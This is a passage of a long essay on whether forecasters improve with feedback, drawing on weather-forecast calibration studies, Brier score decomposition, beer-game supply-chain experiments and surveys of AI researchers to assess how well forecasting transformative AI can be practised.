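In one of the experiments, described in *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World*, Murphy and Winkler (1973) asked two experienced forecasters in Denver for temperature ranges that they judged to have a 50% and a 75% chance of containing the next high or low. Of 132 temperatures, 60 (45%) fell inside the 50% ranges and 97 (73%) fell inside the 75% ranges. Forecasters did not attach probabilities to temperatures in their regular work, so some of their skill seems to have carried over to a new task. However, the sample was only two people,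 and they received lengthy instructions and encouragement to try several practice forecasts first.

Much larger samples exist for rain. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, collected forecasts for 734 weather stations across the United States over two years, from November 2008 to October 2010. These are the National Weather Service's averages:

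| Season | Days ahead | Average forecast | How often it rained |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to March | 1 | 20.1% | 21.8% |
| October to March | 3 | 16.8% | 21.8% |
| April to September | 1 | 18.9% | 22.0% |
| April to September | 3 | 15.8% | 21.9% |

On average, the forecasts for the next day were slightly too dry, and those for three days ahead were clearly too dry. Some of the gap may exist because the Weather Service's website usually left out chances of 10%, and Bickel and colleagues had to count every blank as zero. Averages are also only a rough check, since someone who said 22% every day would match the average almost perfectly.

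Plentiful feedback doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. In the same data, the winter forecasts of The Weather Channel, a commercial broadcaster, gave an average chance of rain of 16.6% for seven days ahead and 23.9% for eight days ahead. It rained about 22% of the time in both cases, so the jump almost certainly came from the company's methods. An earlier study by Bickel and Kim found that the company artificially avoided forecasts of 50%. The company could have found such quirks by checking its own records.

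### Well calibrated on one question, badly on the next

The St. Louis experiment also had a less flattering result. On each occasion, Winkler and Murphy asked the forecasters for the average chance of rain at a point in the metropolitan area, which they estimated every day at work. The forecasters also gave the chance of rain at five particular gauges, the share of the area they expected to get wet, and the chance that rain would fall on at least one of 20 gauges spread across the area.

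The chance of rain somewhere in the area is never lower than the chance at any single gauge, and is usually higher, because a shower that misses one gauge may hit another. Yet the forecasters considerably underestimated how often rain would fall somewhere in the area, and their answers tended to be inconsistent with their other forecasts. On the remaining questions they were accurate and well calibrated.

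The same forecasters, on the same shift and with the same weather charts, handled one question well and badly misjudged another that sounds almost identical. Practice is a likely reason. The Weather Service normally checked its forecasts against a single gauge, so the forecasters had years of feedback on rain at a point and little or none on rain somewhere in the area. They were also unused to estimating the share of the area that would get wet, but the expected share equals the average chance of rain at a point, so their usual answer was already right.

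Confusion about definitions may have contributed. In a survey of almost 700 Weather Service forecasters, only 40% preferred the official definition of a rain probability, while 36% preferred the chance of rain somewhere in the area. Still, Winkler and Murphy had printed the definitions on every response sheet. Together with the Denver result, this suggests that skill at stating probabilities carries over to only some related tasks, and that forecasters may not notice which ones until someone scores their forecasts.

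### Taking a score apart

The formula with which Mellers and colleagues split up the superforecasters' Brier scores comes from Allan Murphy, who published it in 1973. In words, it is:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{calibration error} - \text{discrimination} + \text{base-rate uncertainty}$$

Suppose a forecaster has made ten forecasts:

| Stated chance of rain | Days | Days with rain | Observed frequency |
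|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 60% |

The squared errors for the one wet day and four dry days in the first row add up to $0.64 + 4 \times 0.04 = 0.80$. Those for the three wet days and two dry days in the second row add up to $3 \times 0.04 + 2 \times 0.64 = 1.40$. The total is 2.20, so her Brier score, the mean over the ten days, is 0.22.

It rained on four days out of ten, which makes the base rate 0.4. Murphy's three parts are then:

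$$\text{calibration error} = \frac{5(0.2-0.2)^2 + 5(0.8-0.6)^2}{10} = 0.02$$

$$\text{discrimination} = \frac{5(0.2-0.4)^2 + 5(0.6-0.4)^2}{10} = 0.04$$

$$\text{base-rate uncertainty} = 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$$

They combine to give $0.02 - 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22$, as before.

Someone who knew only the base rate and said 40% every day would have scored 0.24. Sorting the days into a wetter and a drier group improved the forecaster's score by 0.04, but she lost half of that improvement by saying 80% when 60% would have been right.

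She could fix this without learning any more about the weather. If she looks at her record and says 60% on the days when she would have said 80%, her calibration error falls to zero and her score to 0.20. Her lead over the base rate doubles, from 0.02 to 0.04. To improve further, she has to get better at telling wet days from dry ones, which she can't learn from the table.

Ten forecasts are too few to justify the correction, though. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would see rain on three or fewer of five 80% days about 26% of the time by chance. If it had rained on only 300 of 500 such days, luck would no longer be a credible explanation. So someone has to keep records of many forecasts before she can correct herself, whereas a violinist can do it after each attempt.

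### Did feedback make them better?

People who get a lot of feedback might have been well calibrated from the start, so their good calibration doesn't prove that the feedback caused it. The main evidence from working forecasters is the Zierikzee experiment. *Impacts of feedback and experience on the quality of subjective probability forecasts* (Murphy and Daan, 1984) compares the results of its first and second years. *Effects of feedback on probabilistic forecasts of stock prices* (Önkal and Muradoğlu, 1995) lists the experiment among the field studies in which feedback about calibration proved effective.

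Comparing two years of forecasts cannot show how much the "feedback and experience" in Murphy and Daan's title each mattered, or how much the weather did. By the second year, forecasters have had another year of practice as well as any feedback on the first, and the weather may have been easier or harder to forecast.

*The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992) describes a laboratory experiment that varied the feedback people received while keeping the amount of practice the same. People made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions and received feedback before each of the last three. Those who learned only what had happened (outcome feedback) hardly improved. Those who also received information about their calibration became better calibrated and less inclined to give probabilities that were too high. Information about their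 discrimination helped little more than outcome feedback did.

Calibration improved in a single step between the second and third sessions, whereas one would expect a skill that grows with repetition to improve gradually. This fits the ten-forecast example, in which the forecaster only had to learn that events she gave an 80% chance happened 60% of the time. The same account would also explain why feedback about discrimination helped so little. A person can learn that she is bad at separating likely events from unlikely ones and still not know what to look for.

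Önkal and Muradoğlu ran a similar experiment with stocks on the Istanbul exchange. For four weeks, 68 business students forecast the weekly price changes of 34 companies by dividing 100% probability among six possible ranges. All the students learned the new prices, but one randomly chosen group also received its accuracy scores and detailed information on calibration. Only that group's overall score improved from the first week to the last. Its median fell from 0.887 to 0.818 on a version of the Brier score for several outcomes, where lower is again better.

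Someone who gave all six ranges equal probabilities every week would have scored 0.833, so after three rounds of detailed feedback the typical student did only slightly better than a person who knew nothing. Calibration improved in every group, including the one that was told only the prices, but part of this improvement came from the market. The calibration error of the equal-probability forecasts, which involved no learning, also fell, from 0.079 to 0.057. The best-informed group's error fell further, from 0.078 to 0.029. Feedback probably helped, but with only four weeks of prices it is hard to say by how much.

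Forecasts of ranges provide similar evidence. In *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions*, people forecasting time series with artificial-looking trends and noise first gave ranges that were too narrow for their stated confidence, then improved significantly after feedback. The improvement did not come simply from raising all their probabilities.

Bridge players must judge during the bidding whether a pair will win the number of tricks it has promised. In 1987 the psychologist Gideon Keren found that expert players were very well calibrated in these judgments. He argued that this was because they, like weather forecasters, judge the same kind of event repeatedly, so what they learn from one case applies to the next. Many laboratory studies that found overconfidence had used unrelated general-knowledge questions, where learning that you were wrong about the length of a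 river doesn't help you with the date of a battle. Keren's study can't rule out that better players are simply better at judging odds, but his explanation fits the experiments on feedback and the St. Louis forecasters' trouble with an unfamiliar question.

### How much of the skill belongs to the computer models?

Practice with probabilities explains less about discrimination, the ability to tell tomorrow's wet places from the dry ones. That requires information about the atmosphere, much of which now comes from computer models that simulate it. Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014), in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, measured what human forecasters at a US national centre added to those models.

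The comparison between human forecasters and computer models focused mainly on forecasts of where at least an inch of rain would fall in a day. Each forecast received a threat score, which is the area where heavy rain was correctly predicted divided by the total area where it was predicted or fell. A perfect forecast scores 1. Over about two decades, the human forecasters scored 20 to 40% higher than the two main American models on one-day forecasts. Between 2008 and 2012, they also beat the leading European model by 5 to 15%.

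These comparisons somewhat favoured the humans, because they finished their forecasts five to seven hours after the American models' output became available and could use newer information. The humans did not outperform an ensemble, a combination of many model runs, which a program had corrected for the models' recurring errors. The ensemble was ready only an hour before the human forecast. The humans also did not outperform it on extreme rainfall of three inches or more, where other meteorologists had expected human judgment to be most useful.

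The forecasters had improved greatly, but so had the models they used. The American global model's threat score rose from 0.14 in 1993 to 0.25 in 2012. Novak and colleagues estimated that, at its long-run rate of improvement, the model would need about 13 more years to match the forecasters' current score. An earlier estimate, for 2001, was 14 years. The forecasters' lead over the model had therefore stayed roughly the same, which suggests that most of their improvement came from better models and not from growing skill at correcting them.

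Some meteorologists feared that this reliance would erode forecasters' skill. Leonard Snellman of the National Weather Service complained in 1977 that forecasters could come to work, accept the computer's forecast and put it into words, a habit he called "meteorological cancer". Lance Bosart, a meteorologist at the University at Albany, similarly warned in 2003 that forecasters who relied on the models instead of thinking for themselves would lose the ability to step in when the models were wrong.

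The mechanism is plausible because a forecaster who copies the model's number gets feedback on the model's forecast rather than her own judgment, so she is no longer practicing even though she still issues forecasts and sees the outcomes. But Novak and colleagues found no sign of a decline in results. The forecasters' lead over the European model nearly doubled in the five years to 2012. Bosart's worry was how well forecasters would do without the models, and these scores don't measure that.

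By 2022 the argument had moved on to artificial intelligence. In *The Evolving Role of Humans in Weather Prediction and Communication*, Stuart, Hartfield and colleagues (2022) asked whether editing an automated forecast counts as forecasting. They expected forecasters to override the machines less often, perhaps only in dangerous weather, and to spend more time helping people decide what to do. Their view that humans would remain vital to the process is an informed opinion based on webinars and panel discussions within the profession, not on measurements.

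Since then, models trained on decades of past weather, rather than built on the equations of physics, have improved quickly. In tests that Google DeepMind published in 2023, its model GraphCast beat the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' main physics-based model on most measures. The Centre put its own machine-learned model into regular operation in February 2025. The DeepMind tests compared one model with another, so they didn't measure how much a human forecaster can still add.

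### What AI forecasters could borrow

People who forecast AI could copy much of this by replacing vague claims with precisely defined events, stating probabilities, keeping every forecast, and comparing the probabilities with how often the events happened once enough questions have resolved. If the laboratory results carry over, their calibration on short-range questions might improve after only a few rounds of feedback. Their discrimination probably wouldn't improve in the same way, because it depends on knowing which signs of progress matter. Weather forecasters got much of the equivalent knowledge from physics and computing, but no comparable model exists of how AI changes an economy.

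It is also doubtful how far good calibration on short-range questions would carry over to forecasting transformative AI. The St. Louis forecasters did worse when the question changed from rain at one gauge to rain at any of 20, which is a much smaller change than going from next year's test scores to the transformation of society.

The physics of rain has not changed in ten years, so a forecaster's old errors are a good guide to her next ones. AI developers can change their methods and spending within a year or two, and the errors a forecaster has learned to correct may not recur after the change. Rain is also frequent enough that a weather forecaster can check how often it fell on the days she gave it an 80% chance, which no one can do for an event that may happen only once.

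Questions about AI may also depend heavily on one another. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, reviewed theorems showing that a forecaster with logically consistent beliefs should always expect to be well calibrated if she learns the outcome of each event before forecasting the next. Without that feedback, she should expect it only in special cases. For example, someone who wrongly assumes that AI progress will continue at its present pace may give probabilities that are too high on dozens of long-range questions before the first one resolves.

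Finally, rain forecasts don't affect the rain, but forecasts about AI can change what investors, companies and governments do. If forecasters predict that a certain system will cause a disaster and a government bans it as a result, they won't learn whether the system would have caused one.

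## What do people learn when feedback is slow or misleading?

A weather forecaster who is wrong about tomorrow's rain finds out tomorrow, and the forecast doesn't affect the weather. But a shop manager who orders too much beer in March finds out only when it arrives in April, and by then the surplus has changed how much she needs to order in May.

Her shop is a dynamic system, meaning that its present condition depends on its past. The beer in her storeroom is a stock, a quantity that builds up or runs down over time. Deliveries and sales are flows, which fill and drain the stock. She can influence the stock only by ordering more or less beer, and she has to decide on each order while she waits for the previous one to arrive.

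John Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, illustrates the danger of ignoring delays with a hungry diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes. The food takes a while to arrive, so he keeps ordering and ends up with more dinners than he needs. People don't do this in restaurants, but many cooks have burned a meal because they forgot that an electric ring stays hot after they turn it off.

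### The beer game

Sterman, a management scholar at MIT, tested whether people make the diner's mistake when they run a supply chain. His study, which a journal published in 1989, used the Beer Distribution Game, a board game that MIT had developed for teaching. Four players form a chain of retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. In each simulated week, every player goes through the same steps:

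1. Take in any beer that has arrived.
2. Fill the order from the next player down the chain (or from customers, if you are the retailer), and carry over whatever you can't supply as a backlog.
3. Write down your stock or backlog.
4. Decide how much to order from the next player up, or how much to brew if you are the factory.

Beer arrives at least three weeks after a player orders it, and later if the supplier has run out. Each week, a case in stock costs $0.50 and a case of backlog costs $1. Players cannot talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

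Everyone starts with 12 cases. Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week for the rest of the game.

This small change set off large swings. As their stock ran down, players ordered more and more, and the swings grew on the way up the chain. Factories' orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, although customers never bought more than eight. Players' backlogs reached 35 cases on average. Then the beer they had ordered arrived, and their stock climbed to 40.

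| Position | Average cost | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | $383 | $46 |
| Wholesaler | $635 | $50 |
| Distributor | $630 | $54 |
| Factory | $380 | $54 |
| Whole team | $2,028 | $204 |

The benchmark of $204 is the cost of following a simple ordering rule with the best settings for this game. The rule used only information the players had, but Sterman found its settings by simulating the game on a computer, whereas the players had one attempt. They couldn't reasonably be expected to match the benchmark. Still, they spent ten times as much, and these were probably the better teams, because Sterman kept only the 11 of 48 games with reliable records, and the teams with the highest costs were slightly more likely to have made bookkeeping errors.

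### The beer already on its way

The same rule, with worse settings, describes what the players did. In slightly simplified notation, a player's order in week $t$ is

$$O_t = \max\bigl(0,\; L_t + \alpha\,(S' - S_t - \beta\, SL_t)\bigr)$$

Here $L_t$ is the demand the player expects, $S_t$ is the stock on hand minus any backlog, and $SL_t$ is the supply line, the beer ordered but not yet received. Each week the player compares a target, $S'$, with the beer they have, including a fraction $\beta$ of the supply line, and closes a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap.

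On average, the fitted rule explained 71% of the variance in a player's orders. The best value of $\beta$ was 1, but the players averaged 0.34, so a typical player ordered as though counting only about a third of the beer on its way. Only five of the 44 players counted more than two-thirds of it.

For example, suppose customers of a single shop buy 10 cases a week, an order placed in week 1 arrives in week 5, and the owner likes to have 50 cases in stock. A burst pipe ruins 20 of them, leaving 30. If she ignores the supply line, she orders 10 cases to replace the week's sales, plus however many cases her stock is below 50. If she counts it, she also subtracts anything on order beyond the usual 30 cases (the last three weeks' orders).

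| Week | Stock (ignoring) | New order (ignoring) | Stock (counting) | New order (counting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| 5 | 50 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| 6 | 70 | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| 8 | 110 | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| 15 | 50 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| 18 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| 24 | 130 | 0 | 50 | 10 |

The owner who ignores the supply line orders the missing 20 cases four times over. She stops ordering in week 6, but the beer already on its way keeps arriving, and by week 8 she has more than twice the stock she wants. By the time she starts ordering again, in week 15, she is heading for a shortage. Her second surplus is bigger than the first, even though her customers buy 10 cases every week.

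Two factories in Sterman's sample differed in much the same way. The player running the "Grizzly" factory ignored the supply line completely. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 to 20 cases a week, this player's orders rose to 50, and the factory later had 69 cases in stock. At the "Suds" factory, the distributor's orders rose to 50, but the player counted the whole supply line and raised orders by less than the distributor had.

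Most of what the players learned was wrong. After the game, Sterman asked them to draw the pattern of customer demand. Most drew a wave that rose to somewhere between 12 and 40 cases and then collapsed, and they blamed it for their results. Some didn't believe him when he revealed the real pattern. When he asked how they could do better, many wanted better forecasts of demand. But a perfect forecast would not stop someone who ignores the supply line from ordering too much. Croson and Donohue (2006) found support for this in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory*. They told all players the distribution of demand beforehand, and the swings still appeared.

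### Does playing again help?

Sterman's players played only once, so their results can't show whether practice would have improved their play. In *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets*, Paich and Sterman (1992) gave 122 MIT students five attempts at a harder game. Each student launched a new product and set its price and production capacity every quarter for ten simulated years. Sales grew quickly through word of mouth, then fell once most potential customers had bought the product. New capacity took about a year to build, so a student who expanded during the boom could easily find that the capacity was ready only when sales were falling.

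Conditions for learning were good. Students saw complete and accurate results after every decision, had no time limit, and made nearly 200 sets of decisions. They were also taking a course on exactly this kind of system. Paich and Sterman compared them with a simple rule that extrapolated recent growth, aimed for half of the market and added a fixed margin to costs. (The weights in the rule still had to come from somewhere, and the students weren't told them.)

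With practice, the students' average profit rose from 13% of the rule's in the first attempt to 63% in the fifth. But they had nearly stopped improving by then, and the rule still beat them in 83% of fifth attempts. Practice also didn't reduce how much strong word of mouth and rare repeat purchases hurt their profits. In the hardest version, students lost an average of $121 million, while the rule made $229 million.

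The students' decisions suggest why. Over the five attempts they relied less on current demand and more on what they remembered of earlier markets, and their starting guess at the capacity they would need roughly tripled. They barely learned to allow for growth during the year it took to build new capacity. They learned how big this market gets, which helps in the next round of the same game but hardly helps with a different product.

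In an experiment Ernst Diehl ran at MIT, players also did worse when feedback was stronger, meaning that their production had more effect on later sales. *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks* (Diehl, 1989) scored each trial as the lowest possible cost divided by the player's actual cost, so 1 is perfect. The average score was 0.70 when production had no effect on sales, and between 0.44 and 0.56 when the effect was strongest. Players improved over 13 trials but remained well short of the optimum, which is a tougher standard than a simple rule. The length of the delay made no detectable difference. This is an early result, since only nine people finished. Diehl continued the work with Sterman in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (1995).

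Diehl's delays may have done little harm because he had told his players how long each one was. Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman (2009), in *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning*, studied delays by having computer programs divide resources between activities, a simple task, using four learning procedures of differing sophistication. According to Rahmandad's thesis, *Three essays on modeling dynamic organizational processes* (2005), a misperceived delay could significantly impede learning however rational the learner was. For example, if a company cuts training and profits rise at once, even a clever learner that doesn't expect a lag will conclude that training was a waste.

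The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer also found that delays hurt performance. People directing simulated fire brigades against a spreading forest fire did worse when the brigades' reports reached them late. Paich and Sterman point out that people in such studies usually had little relevant training, so an experienced fire chief might cope better.

Other research is more encouraging about practice. Cleotilde Gonzalez and colleagues argued in 2003 that people learn to control dynamic systems by storing examples of situations, what they did, and how well it worked, then reusing what worked when a similar situation comes up. In their study, people who repeatedly ran a simulated water-purification plant improved without anyone explaining the system to them. This is consistent with Paich and Sterman, whose students also improved by remembering earlier rounds. Stored examples work well as long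 as the next case resembles the previous ones, and they may be all that a plant operator needs.

Explaining how a task works can help people when seeing their results doesn't. In *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments* (1993), people managing simulated software projects did best with cognitive feedback, information about how the parts of a task are related. But the benefit may last only while the feedback continues. In an experiment from a 1995 conference paper, people who received cognitive feedback for three rounds did better than a control group, but by the sixth round, after the feedback had stopped, they had fallen back to about the control group's level.

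*The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (Atkins, Wood and Rutgers, 2002) found from participants' stated reasons that they were aware of the complexity but couldn't deal with it effectively.

### When the outcome is noisy

Even prompt, accurate feedback can mislead if chance strongly influenced the outcome. In *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, Niu and Harvey (2022) showed people ten years of inflation figures for each of 20 unnamed countries and asked them to forecast the next year's figure. One group learned the true figure after each of its first ten forecasts, and the other group never did.

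Both groups guessed too high, by an average of 0.22 percentage points with feedback and 0.38 without. The improvement lasted after the feedback stopped, so people had learned something. But their forecasts also became more erratic, with the random part of their error averaging 0.78 points, against 0.68 without feedback. The two effects cancelled out, so the average size of the error was 0.88 points in both groups.

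Niu and Harvey suspect that the true figures made inflation look more volatile, and that people responded by putting more variation into their forecasts. Adding that variation is a mistake, because the best forecast of a volatile series usually lies close to its trend. An AI forecaster could make the same mistake by raising all her estimates after one impressive new system and lowering them after one disappointment.

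### When a forecast changes the outcome

Inflation forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. Niu and Harvey explain that central banks survey the public's expectations partly because people who expect higher prices buy cars and fridges sooner, which pushes prices up.

Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth, who later described kind and wicked environments, analysed in 1978 how people's decisions can keep them from seeing evidence that their judgment is poor. Suppose an interviewer with no skill chooses 20 of 100 job applicants, and the company trains its staff so well that 80% of people succeed, whoever they are. Sixteen of the 20 do well, and the interviewer concludes that she is good at judging applicants. About 64 of the 80 people she rejected would have done well too, but she never sees them at work. She would discover her lack of skill only if the company hired some of the applicants she had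 rejected.

### When growth is exponential

In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extrapolate a rapidly growing index of pollution. Their estimates were far too low, and it was not unusual for two-thirds of the estimates to be under a tenth of the correct figure. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help.

Feedback on short-range forecasts may not correct this error. Suppose something grows by 20% a year and has just reached 100, up from about 83. A person who expects it to keep adding about 17 a year will forecast 117 for next year. The true figure will be 120, so her forecast will be less than 3% too low and she will have little reason to change her method. But her forecast for fifteen years ahead will be about 350, while the true figure will be about 1,540.

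A person with a spreadsheet can avoid that mistake but may make the opposite one. Sales in Paich and Sterman's markets also grew exponentially at first, then dropped once most likely customers had bought the product. Someone who had learned to trust exponential growth would have built the most capacity just before the drop. Even if her forecasts had been accurate during the growth phase, she couldn't have inferred from them when it would end.

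### From beer to AI

None of these experiments involved people forecasting AI, so their lessons for AI are inferences.

Money that a company commits to chips and data centres today can take years to affect its AI systems, because the company has to build the data centre, train a model there and release it. A forecaster who looks only at systems already on the market is like the shop owner who looks only at her shelves. When spending is rising, the forecaster will probably expect too little progress. If spending falls, systems may keep improving for a while because of earlier investment, and the forecaster may wrongly conclude that the cut made no difference.

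Sterman thought that markets such as electronic components are unstable because the supply line is spread among competitors who don't know one another's plans, not because real managers forget what they have ordered. AI companies also keep some of their plans and unreleased models private, so even a careful forecaster can count only part of what is coming.

A forecaster can also learn the wrong lesson when a government acts on her warning. If she gives a 30% chance of a serious AI accident by 2030 and stricter testing then prevents one, her forecast will look too high, and both she and the regulators may lower their next estimates. It would be better to forecast the chance of an accident if there are no new testing rules, but that forecast can't be scored if regulators bring in the rules. Optimistic forecasts of AI's profits can have the opposite problem, because they may attract the investment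 that makes them come true.

A student playing a board game for an hour and a half may be a poor model of a professional forecaster, who has more time, more data and perhaps a computer model, and who is usually trying to predict the system rather than run it. Sterman replies that real information is often late and contradictory, and that consultants and models share many of the same limits. His players included senior executives as well as students. He also found that US production of materials fluctuated more than production of consumer goods between 1947 and 1987. We would expect this if real firms behaved like his players, but many other things could cause it.

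The objection is strongest against the finding that people neglect the supply line. A forecaster who keeps a list of data centres under construction is unlikely to forget them, and a simple formula can include them every time. Paich and Sterman's result is harder to dismiss, because their students had plenty of data and knew a good deal about how the market worked. They still learned mainly what numbers to expect. An AI forecaster could do the same if she noticed that last year's test scores beat her estimates and raised this year's estimates to match. Her forecasts would become more accurate as long as progress continued in the same way, and she could easily mistake that improvement for an understanding of what drives progress.

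## Does forecasting AI meet the criteria for deliberate practice?

Ericsson modelled deliberate practice on the music academy, where a student has a qualified teacher, a goal to hold in mind, immediate feedback, and the chance to try again with corrections. Someone forecasting AI can get fairly close to these conditions on questions that resolve within months, but much less close on five-year questions and hardly at all on twenty-year ones.

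### Who could teach it?

A teacher can be experienced without being qualified. *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed* (Ericsson, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of motivated students who learn to read Tarot cards from an experienced teacher and do all the assigned practice. They are very unlikely to get better at predicting their clients' futures. The teacher has no effective method to pass on, because nobody has found a way to improve at predicting from cards.

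The Good Judgment Project's short course made people more accurate at forecasting up to about a year ahead, so someone who teaches its methods has evidence that they work, at least on political questions. But a class is not individual training. A coach who reviewed one forecaster's record every month, noticed that her 80% forecasts came true only 60% of the time, and gave her exercises to correct this would be much closer to a violin teacher.

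To show that a method works for five-year forecasts, a coach would have to teach it to some people and not to others, then wait five years to compare them. For twenty-year forecasts, one trial would take up half a career. Without these trials, a coach can only hope that methods that work for short-range forecasts also work for long-range ones.

AI researchers are the other obvious candidates to teach forecasting. They can teach a forecaster how the systems work, which she may well need to know. But *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), a large survey of these researchers, distinguishes expertise in AI research from expertise in forecasting AI. A researcher who has never scored her own forecasts may be right that transformative AI will arrive in 2045, but she doesn't know whether her method is worth teaching.

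### What is the forecaster aiming at?

Unlike a violinist, who can imagine the sound she wants before she produces it, a forecaster can't imagine the right answer in advance, because she doesn't know whether the event will happen. She can still aim to be well calibrated, and she knows exactly what would count as a yes if the question is whether any AI system will reach a certain score on a certain test by June.

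In a forecast twenty years out, even the event being forecast is not clearly defined. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, reported that specialists had not agreed how much society must change before AI counts as transformative. When they surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018, they therefore avoided the term and asked when AI systems would be able to do various shares of the tasks that people are paid to do. The median respondent saw a 50% chance that a collection of specialised systems could do half of these tasks within 10 years, 90% of them within 25 years and 99% of them within 50 years. A forecaster who changed only her definition, from half of these tasks to 99%, could therefore move her date by forty years.

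Wording can matter almost as much as the threshold. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* compares two questions from surveys of AI researchers. One asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the other asked when they would be able to do every occupation. An occupation is arguably just a complicated task, so the second date should be no later than the first. But in 2023 the median researcher gave even odds of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116, a gap of 69 years. The gap was 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022. Someone whose answers differ this much probably doesn't have one clear event in mind.

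### Eight attempts in a career

Ericsson requires feedback that is immediate, informative and actionable. A question that resolves in three months doesn't provide this. The wait is longer than the week between music lessons, and the forecaster learns what happened without learning why she was right or wrong. But she does get to try again fairly soon. If each attempt has to wait for the result of the last one, the number of attempts in a career is its length divided by the wait:

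| Wait for the answer | Attempts in 40 years | Attempts that can use an earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 160 | 159 |
| 1 year | 40 | 39 |
| 5 years | 8 | 7 |
| 20 years | 2 | 1 |

If each attempt took five years, someone would need 795 years to match the 159 sets of forecasts that the busiest St. Louis weather forecaster made in under five months.

A forecaster doesn't have to wait for one forecast to come due before making the next. If she made a five-year forecast every year, 36 would come due during a 40-year career. But she would make the first five before seeing any result, and each later one without knowing how the previous four turned out. If she made twenty-year forecasts instead, 21 would come due, and she would make 20 of them before learning how the first turned out.

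A forecaster could also answer a hundred questions each time she makes forecasts. That would help her measure her calibration, but she wouldn't get the results any sooner, and answers that rely on the same assumption, such as continued growth in AI spending, can all be wrong if that assumption is wrong.

Some AI forecasts are hard to score even after their date has passed. The median respondent in the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought that AI could already do 21.5% of human tasks and would be able to do 40% in five years. Those five years ended in 2023. A rain forecast can be checked against an official gauge, but there is no official list of human tasks, so two people could look at the same AI systems and disagree about whether the forecast was right.

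Ericsson's criteria allow repeated attempts at similar or identical tasks. Questions about next quarter's test scores resemble questions about this quarter's, but questions that look five years ahead may be rather different tasks from one another.

### Breaking the job into parts

A violinist who struggles with a concerto can practise one difficult shift of the hand by itself. Volz, Higdon and Lidwell argue more generally in *Deliberate Practice* that the best way to improve a complex skill is to master its components in a systematic order. Forecasting transformative AI has at least six components, some much easier to practise than others.

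| Part of the job | A practice question | When the answer comes |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating a measured trend | What will the top score on this test be in three months? | In months, or at once with old data |
| Choosing a base rate | How often do AI companies release products by the date they announce? | In months |
| Turning evidence into probabilities | Almost any question that resolves soon | In days to months |
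| Building a causal model | How much will scores rise if a company doubles its computing power? | In months for this link, perhaps decades for the whole model |
| Judging social response | Will this AI bill pass by December? | In months for ordinary laws, but not for responses to transformative AI |
| Naming the event | Would two people agree that this scenario counts? | The same day, but only about clarity |

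Trend forecasting is the easiest to practise. A forecaster can cover the last two years of a published chart, write down her forecast, and check it against the real data a minute later. After a few dozen charts, she should have a better sense of how much such trends vary, though she won't necessarily learn to tell when one is about to change direction.

Practice at turning evidence into probabilities is almost as easy to get, because the questions needn't be about AI. The laboratory evidence on feedback is also best for this part of forecasting.

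Forecasters can learn to choose base rates when there are enough similar cases. Someone forecasting whether a company will meet its announced release date can look up hundreds of earlier announcements. But transformative AI is defined as comparable to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and two cases are too few to give a useful frequency or to show whether a forecaster chose the right comparison.

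A forecaster might use a causal model in which more computing power leads to better AI, better AI leads to faster research, and faster research leads to economic growth. She can check the link between computing power and test scores every time a company publishes results. But she may not be able to test the link between automated research and economic growth until the change she is trying to forecast is under way.

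Forecasting how society will respond to AI has the same problem. A forecaster can practise on questions about bills, lawsuits and companies' plans to buy AI software, which resolve within a year or so. But none of these questions involves a government after half its voters have just lost their jobs, when it might behave quite differently.

Defining the event to be forecast gets little attention as a skill, but a forecaster could practise part of it. She could write a definition, give two colleagues a dozen imagined futures, and see whether they agree on which ones qualify. Their disagreements would reveal vague wording the same afternoon, though this kind of exercise can't show whether she has picked the event that matters.

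### Do trained parts make a trained whole?

The tournament course taught separate techniques and improved forecasts overall, which suggests that skills learned separately can work together on short-range questions. But the St. Louis weather forecasters had trouble forecasting rain at any of 20 gauges, which suggests that combining familiar parts can be a separate skill.

For long-range forecasts, the parts that nobody can practise may contribute most of the uncertainty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster measures AI progress on a scale that doubles every $d$ years. She thinks AI will be able to transform the economy at $K$ times today's level, and that companies and governments will then take $s$ years to put it to use. The total wait in years is

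$$T = d\log_2 K + s$$

At first she thinks $d$ could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2 years, $K$ from 8 to about 1,000 (three to ten doublings), and $s$ from 2 to 20 years. Her earliest date is $0.8 \times 3 + 2 = 4.4$ years away and her latest is $1.2 \times 10 + 20 = 32$. After much practice with trends, she correctly narrows $d$ to between 0.95 and 1.05, and her dates now run from 4.9 to 30.5 years. She has removed three-quarters of her uncertainty about $d$, but her range of dates has shrunk by only about 7%.

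The formula also treats the parts as independent. If better AI speeds up AI research, $d$ will fall as the technology approaches $K$. If the public becomes afraid of AI, $s$ may rise and investment may drop, which would raise $d$ too. She wouldn't learn how strong these effects are by practising each part separately.

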